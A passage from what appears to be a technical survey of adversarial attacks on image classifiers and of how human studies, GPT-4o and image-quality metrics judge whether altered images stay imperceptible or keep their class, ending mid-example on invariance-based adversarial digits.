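SemanticAdv, from 2018, is the simplest of the six attacks. It shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image without changing its brightness, and tries up to 1,000 shifts. cAdv feeds misleading hints to a program that colours photographs. Natural Color Fool (NCF) divides the image into regions and recolours each one with colours taken from a large collection of real scenes.

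The other three attacks use diffusion models. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, which adds noise to a photograph by running the last 5 of 20 denoising steps in reverse, adjusts the noisy version to fool a classifier, and then removes the noise. One loss term keeps the layout close to the original. Another spreads the diffusion model's attention evenly over the picture, so that the model no longer links the class name to the object. This is meant to help the image fool other classifiers, but it could also make the object harder for people to recognise.

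Like Zhang and colleagues' concept attack, AdvPP multiplies two probabilities, but it ties the result to one photograph instead of a whole concept. It uses classifier guidance to steer the image towards a wrong class.

Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) comes from *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023). It turns the photograph back into noise, with an automatically written caption as the prompt, and then changes each entry of the noise by at most 0.1. Even this small change can redraw much of the picture, because the early denoising steps set its layout. Chen, Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in DiffAttack. When they reversed 10 steps instead of 5, the FID of its images rose from 66.7 to 97.9, meaning they looked less like real photographs.

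### Why finding no difference does not show sameness

An ordinary significance test can show that people rate altered images differently from real ones. A non-significant result doesn't show that people can't tell them apart, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that altered images really score 0.5 points lower and that the measured difference has a standard error of 0.4. About three in four such studies would find no significant difference. A researcher who wanted an attack to look imperceptible could get that result by recruiting fewer people.

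Fazlija and colleagues instead used an equivalence test called two one-sided tests (TOST). It assumes that the two averages differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points, and requires evidence against this. One test must rule out that real photographs score more than 0.2 points above the altered images, and the other that they score more than 0.2 points below. The researcher can call the ratings equivalent only if both tests are significant. The small study in the example would fail even if its altered images were perfect, because its measurements are too imprecise.

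A failed equivalence test is therefore not proof of a difference. It only means that the study hasn't shown the ratings to be equivalent.

The margin of 0.2 came from a simulation. The team drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied. In the most variable case, the average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, or nearly 0.2 either side of the mean. The margin therefore reflects sampling noise, not the smallest difference that would make someone suspicious.

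The simulation also understates the noise. It drew each group of 50 from only 61 or 74 people, so the groups overlapped heavily, and new groups of 50 would vary roughly twice as much. This could matter for a future attack with a gap close to 0.2, but the gaps in this study are far larger.

The team concluded from the same simulation that 50 participants per attack were enough. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) had planned in *How Real Is Real?* to invite 690 people for each of the first three attacks and have them rate images with a slider from −100 to +100.

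### People noticed all six attacks

Each attack tried to alter all 2,966 photographs. The success rates below are the reported rates per attempt. The gap is the average rating of real photographs minus the average rating of altered images.

| Attack | Success rate | Real photographs | Altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
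| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Fazlija and colleagues present these failures as significant evidence that people can see the changes, although they warn that a non-significant result proves nothing. Their conclusion is still right because the gaps are so large. Even AdvPP's gap is more than five times the 0.2 margin, and NCF's covers over two-thirds of the four-point scale. The paper reports p-values of 1.000 for the test that failed, so a test in the opposite direction, for a gap larger than the margin, would have been highly significant.

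The team had expected the diffusion attacks to be the hardest to notice. AdvPP was the hardest, but SemanticAdv, which only shifts colours, was about as hard to notice as ACA and harder than DiffAttack.

Participants rated the same real photographs differently depending on which altered images they saw alongside them. The real photographs averaged 1.03 alongside NCF's garishly coloured images but 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. People in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also took about eight seconds per image, compared with about six in the others. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore a better measure than the rating of the altered images alone. Ranking the attacks by the altered images' rating alone would put SemanticAdv slightly ahead of ACA.

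The team later ran a seventh experiment on an unrestricted variant of the method that won the 2021 contest. The variant had no access to the robust ResNet-50, and only 108 of its 2,966 images fooled that model. The gap for those 108 images was 1.01, slightly smaller than AdvPP's.

The participants in this study were looking for edits. The advertisement read "How good are you at detecting modified images?", the instructions listed typical signs of editing, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. People who saw the same images without being warned would probably notice fewer changes.

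Some images may also have looked edited for reasons unrelated to the attack. Nearly all the photographs kept their original dimensions, while DiffAttack and AdvPP produce square images, 224 and 256 pixels wide respectively, so people could have recognized the attack images by their shape or lack of sharpness. Photographs passed through the same diffusion model without an attack would have been a useful control.

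It is also unclear how visible the changes would have been if the attacks had targeted an ordinary classifier. To check whether the robust target explained their results, Fazlija and colleagues ran the finished images through four ordinary networks. They found almost no relationship between how real an image looked and how many of these networks it fooled, and concluded that their findings are not specific to one classifier. But the six attacks had made all these images to fool the robust network, so the check can't show whether the attacks would have needed smaller changes to fool an ordinary one.

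### GPT-4o in place of people

A study of one attack costs about £215, so the team tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, as a cheaper judge. They gave it similar instructions and the same scale, and had it rate every image separately. This would cost at most $4.90 per attack.

GPT-4o gave 96% of the real photographs a positive rating, with an average of 1.81. The next table compares its results with people's.

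| Attack | Gap for people | Gap for GPT-4o | Altered images that GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1.31 | 29% |
| ACA | 1.87 | 2.44 | 61% |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 2.71 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 3.32 | 89% |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 3.22 | 90% |
| NCF | 2.72 | 3.31 | 95% |

GPT-4o is unreliable as a filter for single images. It flagged 89% of DiffAttack's images but missed about 70% of AdvPP's, which it rated +0.50 on average, while people rated them −0.52.

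GPT-4o did much better at ranking the attacks. Its ranking by gap differs from people's only in the position of DiffAttack, and all six gaps are far above 0.2. The gap for AdvPP is large even though GPT-4o missed most of the images, because it gave real photographs nearly the highest possible score. In the first version of their paper, in July 2025, Fazlija and colleagues concluded that automated vision systems "do not align with human perception". The revised abstract recommends GPT-4o as a preliminary screen, which fits these figures better.

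GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well catch more of AdvPP's images. The 2026 tests of such models as judges covered other tasks, but they give some reasons for caution. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tests whether thirteen models can replace human annotators. GPT-4o was one of six that failed in every configuration. Attaching an irrelevant image changed 12% to 15% of its verdicts, and editing the prompt changed 9%. The newer GPT-5.2 was somewhat more consistent, with irrelevant images changing 9% to 10% of its verdicts and prompt edits changing 8%. The SCOOTER team avoided the first problem by showing GPT-4o only the image it had to rate, but they used a single prompt.

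*From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) reports a very small direct comparison in which people and models judged whether the clouds in one altered satellite image looked artificial. Of 30 people, 21 said yes, compared with 19 of 37 model votes. The difference could easily be due to chance, and a single image can't show how well the models judge others.

### Image-quality scores in place of people

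The team also tried automatic image-quality measures, which many attack papers use in place of a human study. Chen, Chen and colleagues, for example, used FID to judge how imperceptible DiffAttack's images are. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight measures into one score, and NCF, the attack people noticed most, had the best score by a wide margin.

One of the eight is a newer version of FID that compares the collections using features from a different network. It ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order from people.

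| Attack | Altered images | Gap for people | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,735 | 2.72 | 147 |
| cAdv | 914 | 2.59 | 548 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 2.39 | 696 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 1.87 | 793 |
| SemanticAdv | 422 | 1.98 | 1,329 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1.11 | 1,865 |

The number of images may explain much of this. Small samples inflate the Fréchet distance, and the attacks with fewer successes have larger distances, except for cAdv. NCF succeeded so often that its images cover almost the whole collection of photographs, while AdvPP's cover only 241 of them. Even the unaltered originals of those 241 would differ somewhat from the full collection.

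Kernel distance, which is much less sensitive to sample size, ranked NCF third, behind SemanticAdv and AdvPP. Its ranking still differed from people's judgments of ACA and DiffAttack, which it placed last. So measures that compare whole collections of images seem to be poor substitutes for human judgment, but NCF's first place is weaker evidence of this than it appears.

Another weakness of scores that rate an image without its original is that an attractive picture of something else would score just as well. Chen, Li and colleagues tested ACA's images with five such scores, and the images scored higher than the original photographs on all five. The researchers suggest that this is partly because the scores were trained on ratings of how attractive a picture is.

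Fazlija and colleagues found that, of 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, TOPIQ agreed with people most consistently. Even so, its rank correlation with people's ratings of single images exceeded 0.3 for only one attack, SemanticAdv (0.46). The correlation was 0.27 for DiffAttack, between 0.09 and 0.14 for AdvPP, NCF and ACA, and slightly below zero for cAdv.

Some of these correlations are low partly because the human ratings are noisy. NCF's participants gave about 3,050 ratings to 1,839 different images, fewer than two per image, so even a perfect measure could not have predicted the averages well. The correlations for SemanticAdv and AdvPP are more informative because each image had about nine or ten ratings. TOPIQ's correlation was 0.46 for SemanticAdv and 0.10 for AdvPP, so it may work well for changes in colour and badly for the subtler distortions of a diffusion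 model.

These measures, like the VAE-based validators, don't use the intended label, so they wouldn't reliably detect a changed label. TOPIQ does use the original image, but a low score doesn't show whether the object has changed or only its colour.

### When it matters whether people notice

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who cites security as the reason for studying a set of attack rules should describe at least one realistic situation in which those rules would apply. The rule that people must not notice the change could apply when a seller of banned goods uploads photographs to a marketplace that screens them with a classifier and has staff check a sample. A photograph with bright red grass might get past the classifier but attract the attention of the staff. If nobody looked at the photographs, the seller would have no reason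 to make the changes hard to notice.

Even in the first case, the SCOOTER rating may be too strict. Participants had to count an ordinary social-media filter as a modification, but moderators see filtered photographs all day and wouldn't find one suspicious. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, similarly treat suspiciousness in written text as separate from imperceptibility.

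Whether people notice that an image was altered doesn't matter for a test of recognition. People can easily tell that a photo of a purple lemon was edited, but it still shows a lemon. If an edit turns the lemon into an orange so well that nobody notices, a classifier that answers "orange" is right.

Which attack is most useful depends on the purpose. NCF did worst on imperceptibility, but it only changes colours, so people can probably still recognise most of the objects. If so, a network trained to resist attacks made real errors on around nine in ten of the photographs NCF altered. Someone testing whether that network relies too much on colour would learn more from NCF than from AdvPP, which fooled it only 8% of the time.

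### ACA and the question about the label

ACA and SemanticAdv had nearly the same gap (1.87 and 1.98), so by the study's measure they are about equally noticeable. But SemanticAdv leaves every outline in a photograph in place, while Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's output as entirely new images that "only vaguely resemble" the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. A rating of "probably modified" doesn't show whether the object is still recognisable.

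The four ordinary networks label 99% of the original photographs correctly, so they can be used for the same kind of check as in the study by Dunn's group. The share of altered images that all four label differently from the original is a rough upper limit on the share that plainly show something else. This share was 53% for ACA, 17% for DiffAttack and between 1% and 5% for the other four attacks.

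If ACA preserved every label, it found real errors on 43% of the photographs. If every image in that 53% lost its label, the figure falls to about 20%, and ambiguous images could lower it further. The same calculation barely changes SemanticAdv's figure, which stays at about 14%.

An experiment in the paper that introduced ACA gives another reason for doubt. Chen, Li and colleagues made images to fool one network and tested them on nine others. ACA's success rate was between 51% and 66% on all nine, while NCF's ranged from 21% to 68%. They attribute ACA's consistency to the way it changes the content of natural images, which doesn't depend on the classifier's design. However, pictures that no longer show their original class would also produce similar rates on every good classifier.

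The diffusion model alone did not cause these failures. When Chen, Li and colleagues ran photographs through it without an attack, the average error rate rose only from 6.8% to 7.4%. They acknowledge that the attack sometimes changes the main subject and suspect that the automatic captions describe some photographs badly, but they don't report how often this happens.

Asking participants what each image showed would have settled much of this. They could have chosen from the original class, the classifier's answer, both, something else and nothing recognisable. For ACA, their answers would have divided about 1,270 reported successes into real classifier errors, correct classifications and images with no agreed label.

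Researchers can also ask a graded question. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), 30 people saw an object with an invented name beside an altered version and rated on a seven-point scale whether both could have that name. Researchers could use a scale like this to measure how far an attack can change an object before people begin to doubt it is the same kind of thing.

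## Two methods of 2026 for keeping generated images in their class

A tester can have people throw out the images that have lost their class, or can constrain the generator so that it makes fewer of them. Two papers from early 2026, which share two authors, use the second method. Merabishvili and colleagues (February) keep a GAN's latent vectors close to their average. Weissl and colleagues (January) keep each attack image close to the image that a diffusion model generated before the attack. Both teams report that people saw the intended class more often, but both asked a yes-or-no question, which can itself raise that rate.

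### Truncation

Merabishvili and colleagues use StyleGAN, a GAN that first turns the random latent vector z into another latent vector, w, and then draws the image from w. Write w̄ for the average of w over many draws. Truncation replaces w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where ψ lies between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.6 each vector keeps 60% of its distance from the average. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, explains why this tends to improve the pictures. Unusual images are scarce in the training data, so the generator probably draws them badly.

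The attack uses the search from an earlier tool called Mimicry. It generates an image of the intended class, say a 4, and picks as rivals the classes that the classifier ranks next, say a 9. It truncates the 4's latent vector, blends in some of a 9's, and looks for the smallest blend that changes the classifier's output. The blended image must also stay similar to the unblended one on two automatic measures. A simpler technique, "first-flip", skips the blending and lowers ψ in steps until the output changes.

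With a fixed ψ, the program discards a seed unless the classifier confidently gives its untruncated image the intended label. The adaptive version instead keeps a seed that fails this test and lowers its ψ step by step until the image passes. Images from seeds rescued this way tend to lie near the classifier's boundary, so a small blend is enough to cross it. Of the 15 failures that people confirmed in the adaptive MNIST run, 12 came from rescued seeds.

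### Digits, clothes and small photographs

Each run ended with 25 misclassified images for people to judge. The table gives the share they confirmed as failures, with the number of seeds per confirmed failure in brackets. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags.

| Truncation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% (46) | 92% (19) | 52% (21) |
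| ψ = 0.9 | 48% (43) | 96% (21) | 52% (19) |
| ψ = 0.8 | 64% (29) | 100% (29) | 64% (16) |
| ψ = 0.7 | 56% (39) | 100% (28) | 60% (17) |
| ψ = 0.6 | 80% (23) | 96% (16) | 68% (9) |
| ψ = 0.5 | 68% (26) | 100% (21) | 64% (7) |
| Adaptive | 60% (11) | 88% (8) | 52% (20) |
| First-flip | 76% (26) | 100% (4) | 64% (17) |

On MNIST, the share rose from 11 of 25 to 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6 (p ≈ 0.02). That comparison is biased in favor of truncation because 0.6 was the best of five settings, but the upward trend across all the fixed settings is also unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01). On CIFAR-10, the rise from 13 to 17 images could easily be chance, and Fashion-MNIST had little room for improvement.

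The adaptive version needed less than half as many seeds per confirmed failure as any fixed setting on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, though it barely helped on CIFAR-10. Using fewer seeds saves computing time. Merabishvili and colleagues describe it as a saving in human effort, but people look only at the 25 images at the end, never at the seeds. On MNIST they had to judge more images per confirmed failure with the adaptive version (1.67) than at ψ = 0.6 (1.25).

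Nobody judged the truncated images before the blending, so it is unclear whether truncation protects a digit during the search or provides a better digit to start from. One published first-flip example suggests that truncation can repair a bad starting digit. The assessors rejected the untruncated image, although the classifier gave it the intended label. With truncation at ψ = 0.55, they accepted the image and the classifier misclassified it.

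Strong truncation could also do harm. In StyleGAN's formula, w̄ is an average over all latent vectors, and in a generator of ten digits that average doesn't belong to any particular digit. This might be why the MNIST share falls again at ψ = 0.5, although chance alone could explain a drop from 20 images to 17.

### Asking yes or no

Merabishvili and colleagues sorted the images into folders by intended class. Two assessors, who knew the class but not the classifier's output, answered "Is this image a valid example of this class?" They discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Maryam and colleagues, by contrast, had people choose one of the ten digits or "Not a handwritten digit".

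The difference matters most for the blended images that this search produces. People choosing from a list of digits call an image a 4 only if it looks more like a 4 than like any other digit, while people asked whether it is a 4 can say yes as long as it looks enough like one. In an invented example, 100 people see an image halfway between a 4 and a 9. About 50 would choose "4" from a list, but 90 might say yes if asked whether it is a 4, and 90 might also say yes if asked whether it is a 9.

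Annotators also choose a class more often when it is proposed to them. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023), which studies the labelling of ambiguous images, calls this the default effect. In a folder of supposed 4s, every image comes with the proposal that it is a 4.

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) measured how much workers' labels for ordinary photographs depend on the question they are asked. ImageNet's creators had asked workers whether a photograph contained one named class. Tsipras and colleagues asked the same question about several plausible classes for each of 10,000 photographs. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted another class at least as often as the official one. They often accepted several classes even when they saw only one object. When new workers saw the candidate classes side by side and had to choose among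 them, they chose far fewer.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. People may say that an ugly but readable 4 is not a "valid example", even though they would label it a 4 if they could choose the label freely.

People have judged Mimicry's images both by choosing from a list of classes and by answering a yes-or-no question, so the two question formats can be roughly compared. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), which introduced Mimicry, about 20 people per collection picked the classes they recognised from a list that included "Not applicable". The yes-or-no figures below come from the untruncated runs by Merabishvili and colleagues and, for ImageNet, from the survey by Weissl and colleagues.

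| Images from Mimicry | Intended class, free choice | Intended class, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46% | 44% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 42% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47% | 52% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 19% | 25% |

The studies used different people and images, and partly different classifiers, classes and search goals, so small gaps between their results aren't meaningful, but the gap for Fashion-MNIST is too big to ignore. Its classes include T-shirt, shirt, pullover and coat, and a blurry grey picture of one can pass for another. In the free-choice study, about a quarter of the answers for Fashion-MNIST named a class that was neither the intended one nor the search's target, compared with 8% for MNIST. People have much firmer ideas about what counts as a 4. The 92% to 100% for Fashion-MNIST may therefore reflect the question people were asked more than the generator, while the MNIST figures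 look more reliable.

If the question inflates the results for every setting equally, the ranking of the settings still holds. The assessors could have checked this by answering the same question about the class the classifier predicted. A "yes" to both classes would mark an image as ambiguous.

Asking people to choose from all thousand ImageNet classes is impractical, but they can be given a shorter list. Maryam and colleagues offered the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier predicted most often, and two options for anything else. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) showed people up to eight candidate labels and had them mark each one "yes", "no" or "maybe", using "yes" only when they were 95% sure. Annotators in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) needed only about two seconds to choose a class, although their form showed a suggested class first.

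### Steering a diffusion model with a copied network

The method of Weissl and colleagues, HyNeA, leaves the diffusion model's own weights unchanged and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers, which they call a hypernetwork. Where a layer F of the original has a copy G, the combined model computes

F(z) + γ · G(z + c).

Here z is the half-finished image as it reaches that layer, c is a signal made from the classifier's prediction, and γ sets how strongly the copy affects the result. At the start γ is zero, so the first image is exactly what the diffusion model would have generated without the copy.

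The design comes from ControlNet, a way of making a diffusion model follow a sketch or a pose, which has to learn from many pairs of pictures and control signals. HyNeA needs no such collection. It trains the copy afresh for every attack image, using the loss

‖A − B‖ + ( −ŷ_t + log Σ exp(ŷ_c) ).

The first part is the pixel distance between the first picture A and the current picture B. The second part is small when the classifier's score ŷ_t for the target class t is well above its scores for the other classes. On ImageNet, HyNeA took about 25 classifier evaluations per image on average, compared with about 700 for the genetic search by Maryam and colleagues and 2,500 for Mimicry. However, HyNeA needs the classifier's gradients, while the other two need only its outputs.

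Weissl and colleagues also suggest why an unrestrained latent search spoils images. A diffusion model is designed to start from noise that follows a standard normal distribution, and the genetic search keeps adding to that noise. With 16,384 entries, a rise of just 2.6% in the variance makes about half the vectors longer than 99% of ordinary draws. By their calculation, most vectors pass that point within the 28 rounds of an average ImageNet search. The calculation adds the step size δ to the variance in every round, whereas the formula in Maryam and colleagues adds δ², which is far smaller, so the drift should be slower. But δ doubles whenever the search stalls, so about four stalled rounds in a row would be enough to raise the variance by 2.6%. HyNeA avoids the problem because it doesn't change the noise.

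The pixel distance in the loss keeps an image close to its initial version but doesn't directly keep it in its class. For ImageNet, closeness to the initial version is a reasonable substitute for class membership, because the diffusion model generated that version for a known class and the classifier classified it correctly.

On faces, HyNeA tries to reverse one attribute, such as eyeglasses. Weissl and colleagues write that it can make the attribute appear or disappear, as judged by the classifier. If the glasses really vanish from the picture, a classifier that stops detecting them is right. HyNeA's misclassification rate on faces is 100%, but that rate counts every change of output, including any correct ones. The human survey of labels covered only ImageNet, so it doesn't show how many of the changes on faces were errors.

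### Label, realism and doubt

In that survey, 20 people said whether each image showed its intended class (yes, no or unsure) and rated its realism from 1 to 5. Weissl and colleagues rescaled the realism ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and reported the share of "unsure" answers as an ambiguity score.

| Method | Images | Label preservation | Realism | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 0.787 | 0.750 | 2.5% |
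| Mimicry | 20 | 0.287 | 0.388 | 7.5% |
| Genetic diffusion search | 4 | 0.463 | 0.438 | 7.5% |

The averages and standard deviations are consistent with counting "unsure" as half a "yes". If answers were scored this way, the plain "yes" answers were 155 of 200 for HyNeA (77.5%), 50 of 200 for Mimicry (25%) and 17 of 40 for the genetic search (42.5%).

Asking people separately about an image's label and its realism is better than asking only whether it is a "valid example", because they can then report that a cartoonish shark is still a shark.

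The ambiguity score is of limited use because it counts only the doubt that raters report. If five of ten raters are confident that an image of a bird halfway between a cock and a hen shows a cock, and the other five are confident that it doesn't, the score is zero. The low agreement between raters in this survey suggests that many more images were doubtful than the 2.5% implies.

The yes-or-no question is a particular concern here because seven of the ten classes have a close relative on the list: three sharks, two rays, and a cock and a hen. HyNeA's images always ended in one of the two classes that the classifier had ranked highest for the first picture, so a tiger shark probably often became another kind of shark. Few people could tell the sharks apart, and someone asked only whether an image shows a tiger shark may well say yes to a great white.

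This can't explain all of HyNeA's lead, because Mimicry also aimed for the classifier's second choice and people still rejected most of its images. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but some of it may come from HyNeA's newer generator. The survey didn't include images from before the attack, which could have settled this.

### What restraint may leave out

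Like a strict validator, a restrained generator may lose some oddly written digits that people can read but the classifier can't. Suppose the slant of a 7 follows a normal distribution along one direction of latent space. Without truncation, 4.6% of 7s lie more than two standard deviations from the average. At ψ = 0.6, only about 0.09% do, because a vector has to start more than 3.3 standard deviations out to remain beyond two. Strongly slanted 7s become about fifty times rarer. If those are the 7s the classifier misreads, the human-confirmed share could rise while the test misses most of the weakness.

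Truncation does seem to lose some good images. *Exploring and Exploiting Hubness Priors for High-Quality GAN Latent Sampling* (2022) selects good latent vectors by another method and finds some of them far from the average, where truncation at ψ = 0.7 would miss them. It may be possible to limit the vectors more selectively. *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) reports that the vectors behind visible artefacts have unusually large values, mainly in a few directions, and reduces the artefacts while keeping much of the variety.

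Merabishvili and colleagues measured variety as the average LPIPS distance between confirmed images, though two images can look very different and still expose the same fault. With truncation at ψ = 0.6, the average was 22% lower on MNIST, 31% lower on Fashion-MNIST and 10% lower on CIFAR-10 than without truncation. With the adaptive version, which leaves a seed alone if its image already passes, it was 30% higher on MNIST, 11% lower on Fashion-MNIST and almost unchanged on CIFAR-10. Each average comes from 11 to 25 images and also depends on which classes those images belong to.

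On all three collections, the search also found more confirmed failures per seed at ψ = 0.6 than without truncation. Truncation may still have narrowed the kinds of failure the search found. A tester could check whether the truncated generator can produce images like the confirmed failures from the untruncated runs.

Some testers deliberately look for rare images instead. CIT4DNN, a tool from 2024, searches the rare combinations in a VAE's latent space. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that rare images are not necessarily the ones a classifier gets wrong. That is fair, but a test that excludes rare images can't show whether the classifier gets them wrong.

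Weissl and colleagues measured the variety of HyNeA's images by how much they differ in the internal features of a separate network. On ImageNet, HyNeA's images varied more than those of either baseline, but in a driving test the genetic search produced more variety. The measure includes images regardless of what people saw in them, so a ruined picture can raise it. Each HyNeA image also stays close to the picture it started from, so most of the variety must come from the diffusion model's ordinary output, and the tests will rarely include scenes that the model seldom generates.

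The pixel penalty favours the smallest change that fools the classifier. For an ordinary classifier that is often faint noise, so the penalty could also lead HyNeA to add that. Cleaning the images with DiffPure, as Collins and colleagues did with NatADiff's, would show how many of the errors remain. If few did, the images would still match their labels, but mainly because HyNeA had produced the kind of small perturbation that Weissl and colleagues wanted to avoid.

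## Norm-bounded images that change their label

HyNeA uses a penalty to keep each attack image close to a picture of a known class, but the search can still move far from that picture if other terms in its objective outweigh the penalty. A norm-bounded attack sets a hard limit on how much an image can change, so testers usually give every image within the limit its original label without checking. When researchers asked people to check, first with digits and later with small photographs, some of the labels were wrong.

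### Errors that count as correct answers

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example". It means an altered image in which people see a new class while the classifier's answer stays the same. Starting from a correctly classified image x, the attacker looks for an image x* such that

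o(x*) ≠ o(x) and f(x*) = f(x).

That first paper set no limit on the size of the change. The group made ImageNet images of quite different things, and a network gave each image exactly the same set of 1,000 class confidences. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) also studies large changes, which leave the network's answer the same but stop people from recognizing the object.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that the attack is trivial without a limit on how much the image changes, because any digit that the classifier misreads as an 8 would count as an altered 8. They therefore require that ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε and that people can still assign the image to a class. If the change gives the image a new class but the classifier still gives the original label, a standard norm-bounded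 test counts that answer as correct.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) gives a simple example, a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so changes of less than 0.5 have almost no effect and the classifier looks extremely robust. But someone can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes with a brightness of 0.4. People see a 4, but the rounding erases the new strokes, so the classifier still outputs 1.

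### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues made their images without using any classifier, so that they could test every classifier with the same set of human labels. Their program starts from a test digit and searches the training digits of other classes for the closest match. It may rotate a candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it or resize it, since these changes should not alter which digit people see.

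With an L∞ limit, the program then moves every pixel of the test digit towards the match as far as ε allows. With the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, copying the whole match would change more pixels than necessary. So the program groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries every combination of clusters and uses an AC-GAN to estimate which result looks most like a digit. In the paper's example, an 8 and a matched 3 differ in three clusters, and changing one of them is enough. The successful L0 images differ from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average.

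One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

The L∞ budgets were 0.3, the same as in the public MNIST contest, and 0.4. At 0.4, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 and the black background can brighten to 0.4. At 0.5, both could become the same grey, and the digit would vanish.

### What 40 people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. An altered digit counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

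| Altered digits | Label changed |
|---|---|
| L0, by program | 55% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% and 21% are probably a little too high. The paper also reports that 34 of the 100 L0 images kept their label and 18 produced no agreement, and adding the 55 that changed would make 107 images. The 2019 version of the study gives 48 L0 images and 14 L∞ images at the 70% threshold, but its table lists 55% and 21%. The higher figures probably include images where the most common answer was a new digit but fewer than 70% chose it. At the 70% threshold, a change of 0.3 per pixel altered about one label in seven.

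At a budget of 0.4, the person with the image editor succeeded more than twice as often as the program. Nearly nine in ten digits can be changed into another digit within that budget, so the program's 37% measures only how well one fairly crude search works.

### Robust classifiers agreed with people less often

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six classifiers on the images whose labels had changed. The table shows how often four of them gave the new label people had chosen. Binary-ABS is a defence built specifically for MNIST.

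| Classifier | L0 | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

A classifier that works as its designers intended is almost guaranteed a low robustness figure. If a network classifies a digit correctly and keeps that answer under every change of up to 0.3, it will be wrong whenever such a change turns the image into a different digit.

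The size of the undefended network's lead is less certain. The middle column is based on about 21 images. In the 2019 version, the undefended network gave the new label for 54% of the L0 images and none of the L∞ images, which was no better than the best robust classifiers.

A second experiment is more convincing because the networks differed only in their training. The group trained the same network design against L∞ changes of increasing size, up to 0.4, and the networks trained against larger changes matched human labels less often. Even training at 0.2 made a network worse than an undefended one on the images altered by 0.3 or more. Yet the same training gave almost no protection against ordinary attacks of that size. Under PGD with changes of up to 0.3, the network's accuracy was 6%.

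Certified defences have the same problem. One provably gives at least 87% of test digits their original label under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 program-made images with changes of that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. These results don't contradict the proof, which covers only the original label. The two agreement rates match the shares of images that had kept their label, so the network was apparently right about those images and wrong about nearly all the others.

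### Two classes closer together than the budget

The only assumption behind the argument for a trade-off is that pixel distance doesn't match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is barely visible.

For a given image, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people would place in another class. Some images of its own class will be farther away than that. If the budget ε is below ε*, the test leaves out those farther images, and a classifier that passes may still get them wrong. If ε is above ε*, a classifier can pass only by mislabelling the nearby image of the other class. A distance measure that always matched human judgement would avoid both problems, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because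 a program with such a measure could label any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

A small example, simplified from a model in their paper, shows how this affects a test. Suppose two numbers describe each image. The first describes a mark that decides the class, so people answer "A" when it is above zero and "B" when it is below. In the test collection, it is always +0.5 or −0.5. The second number is brightness, which is +1 or −1. Brightness has nothing to do with the class, but in this collection 99% of the As are bright and 99% of the Bs are dark.

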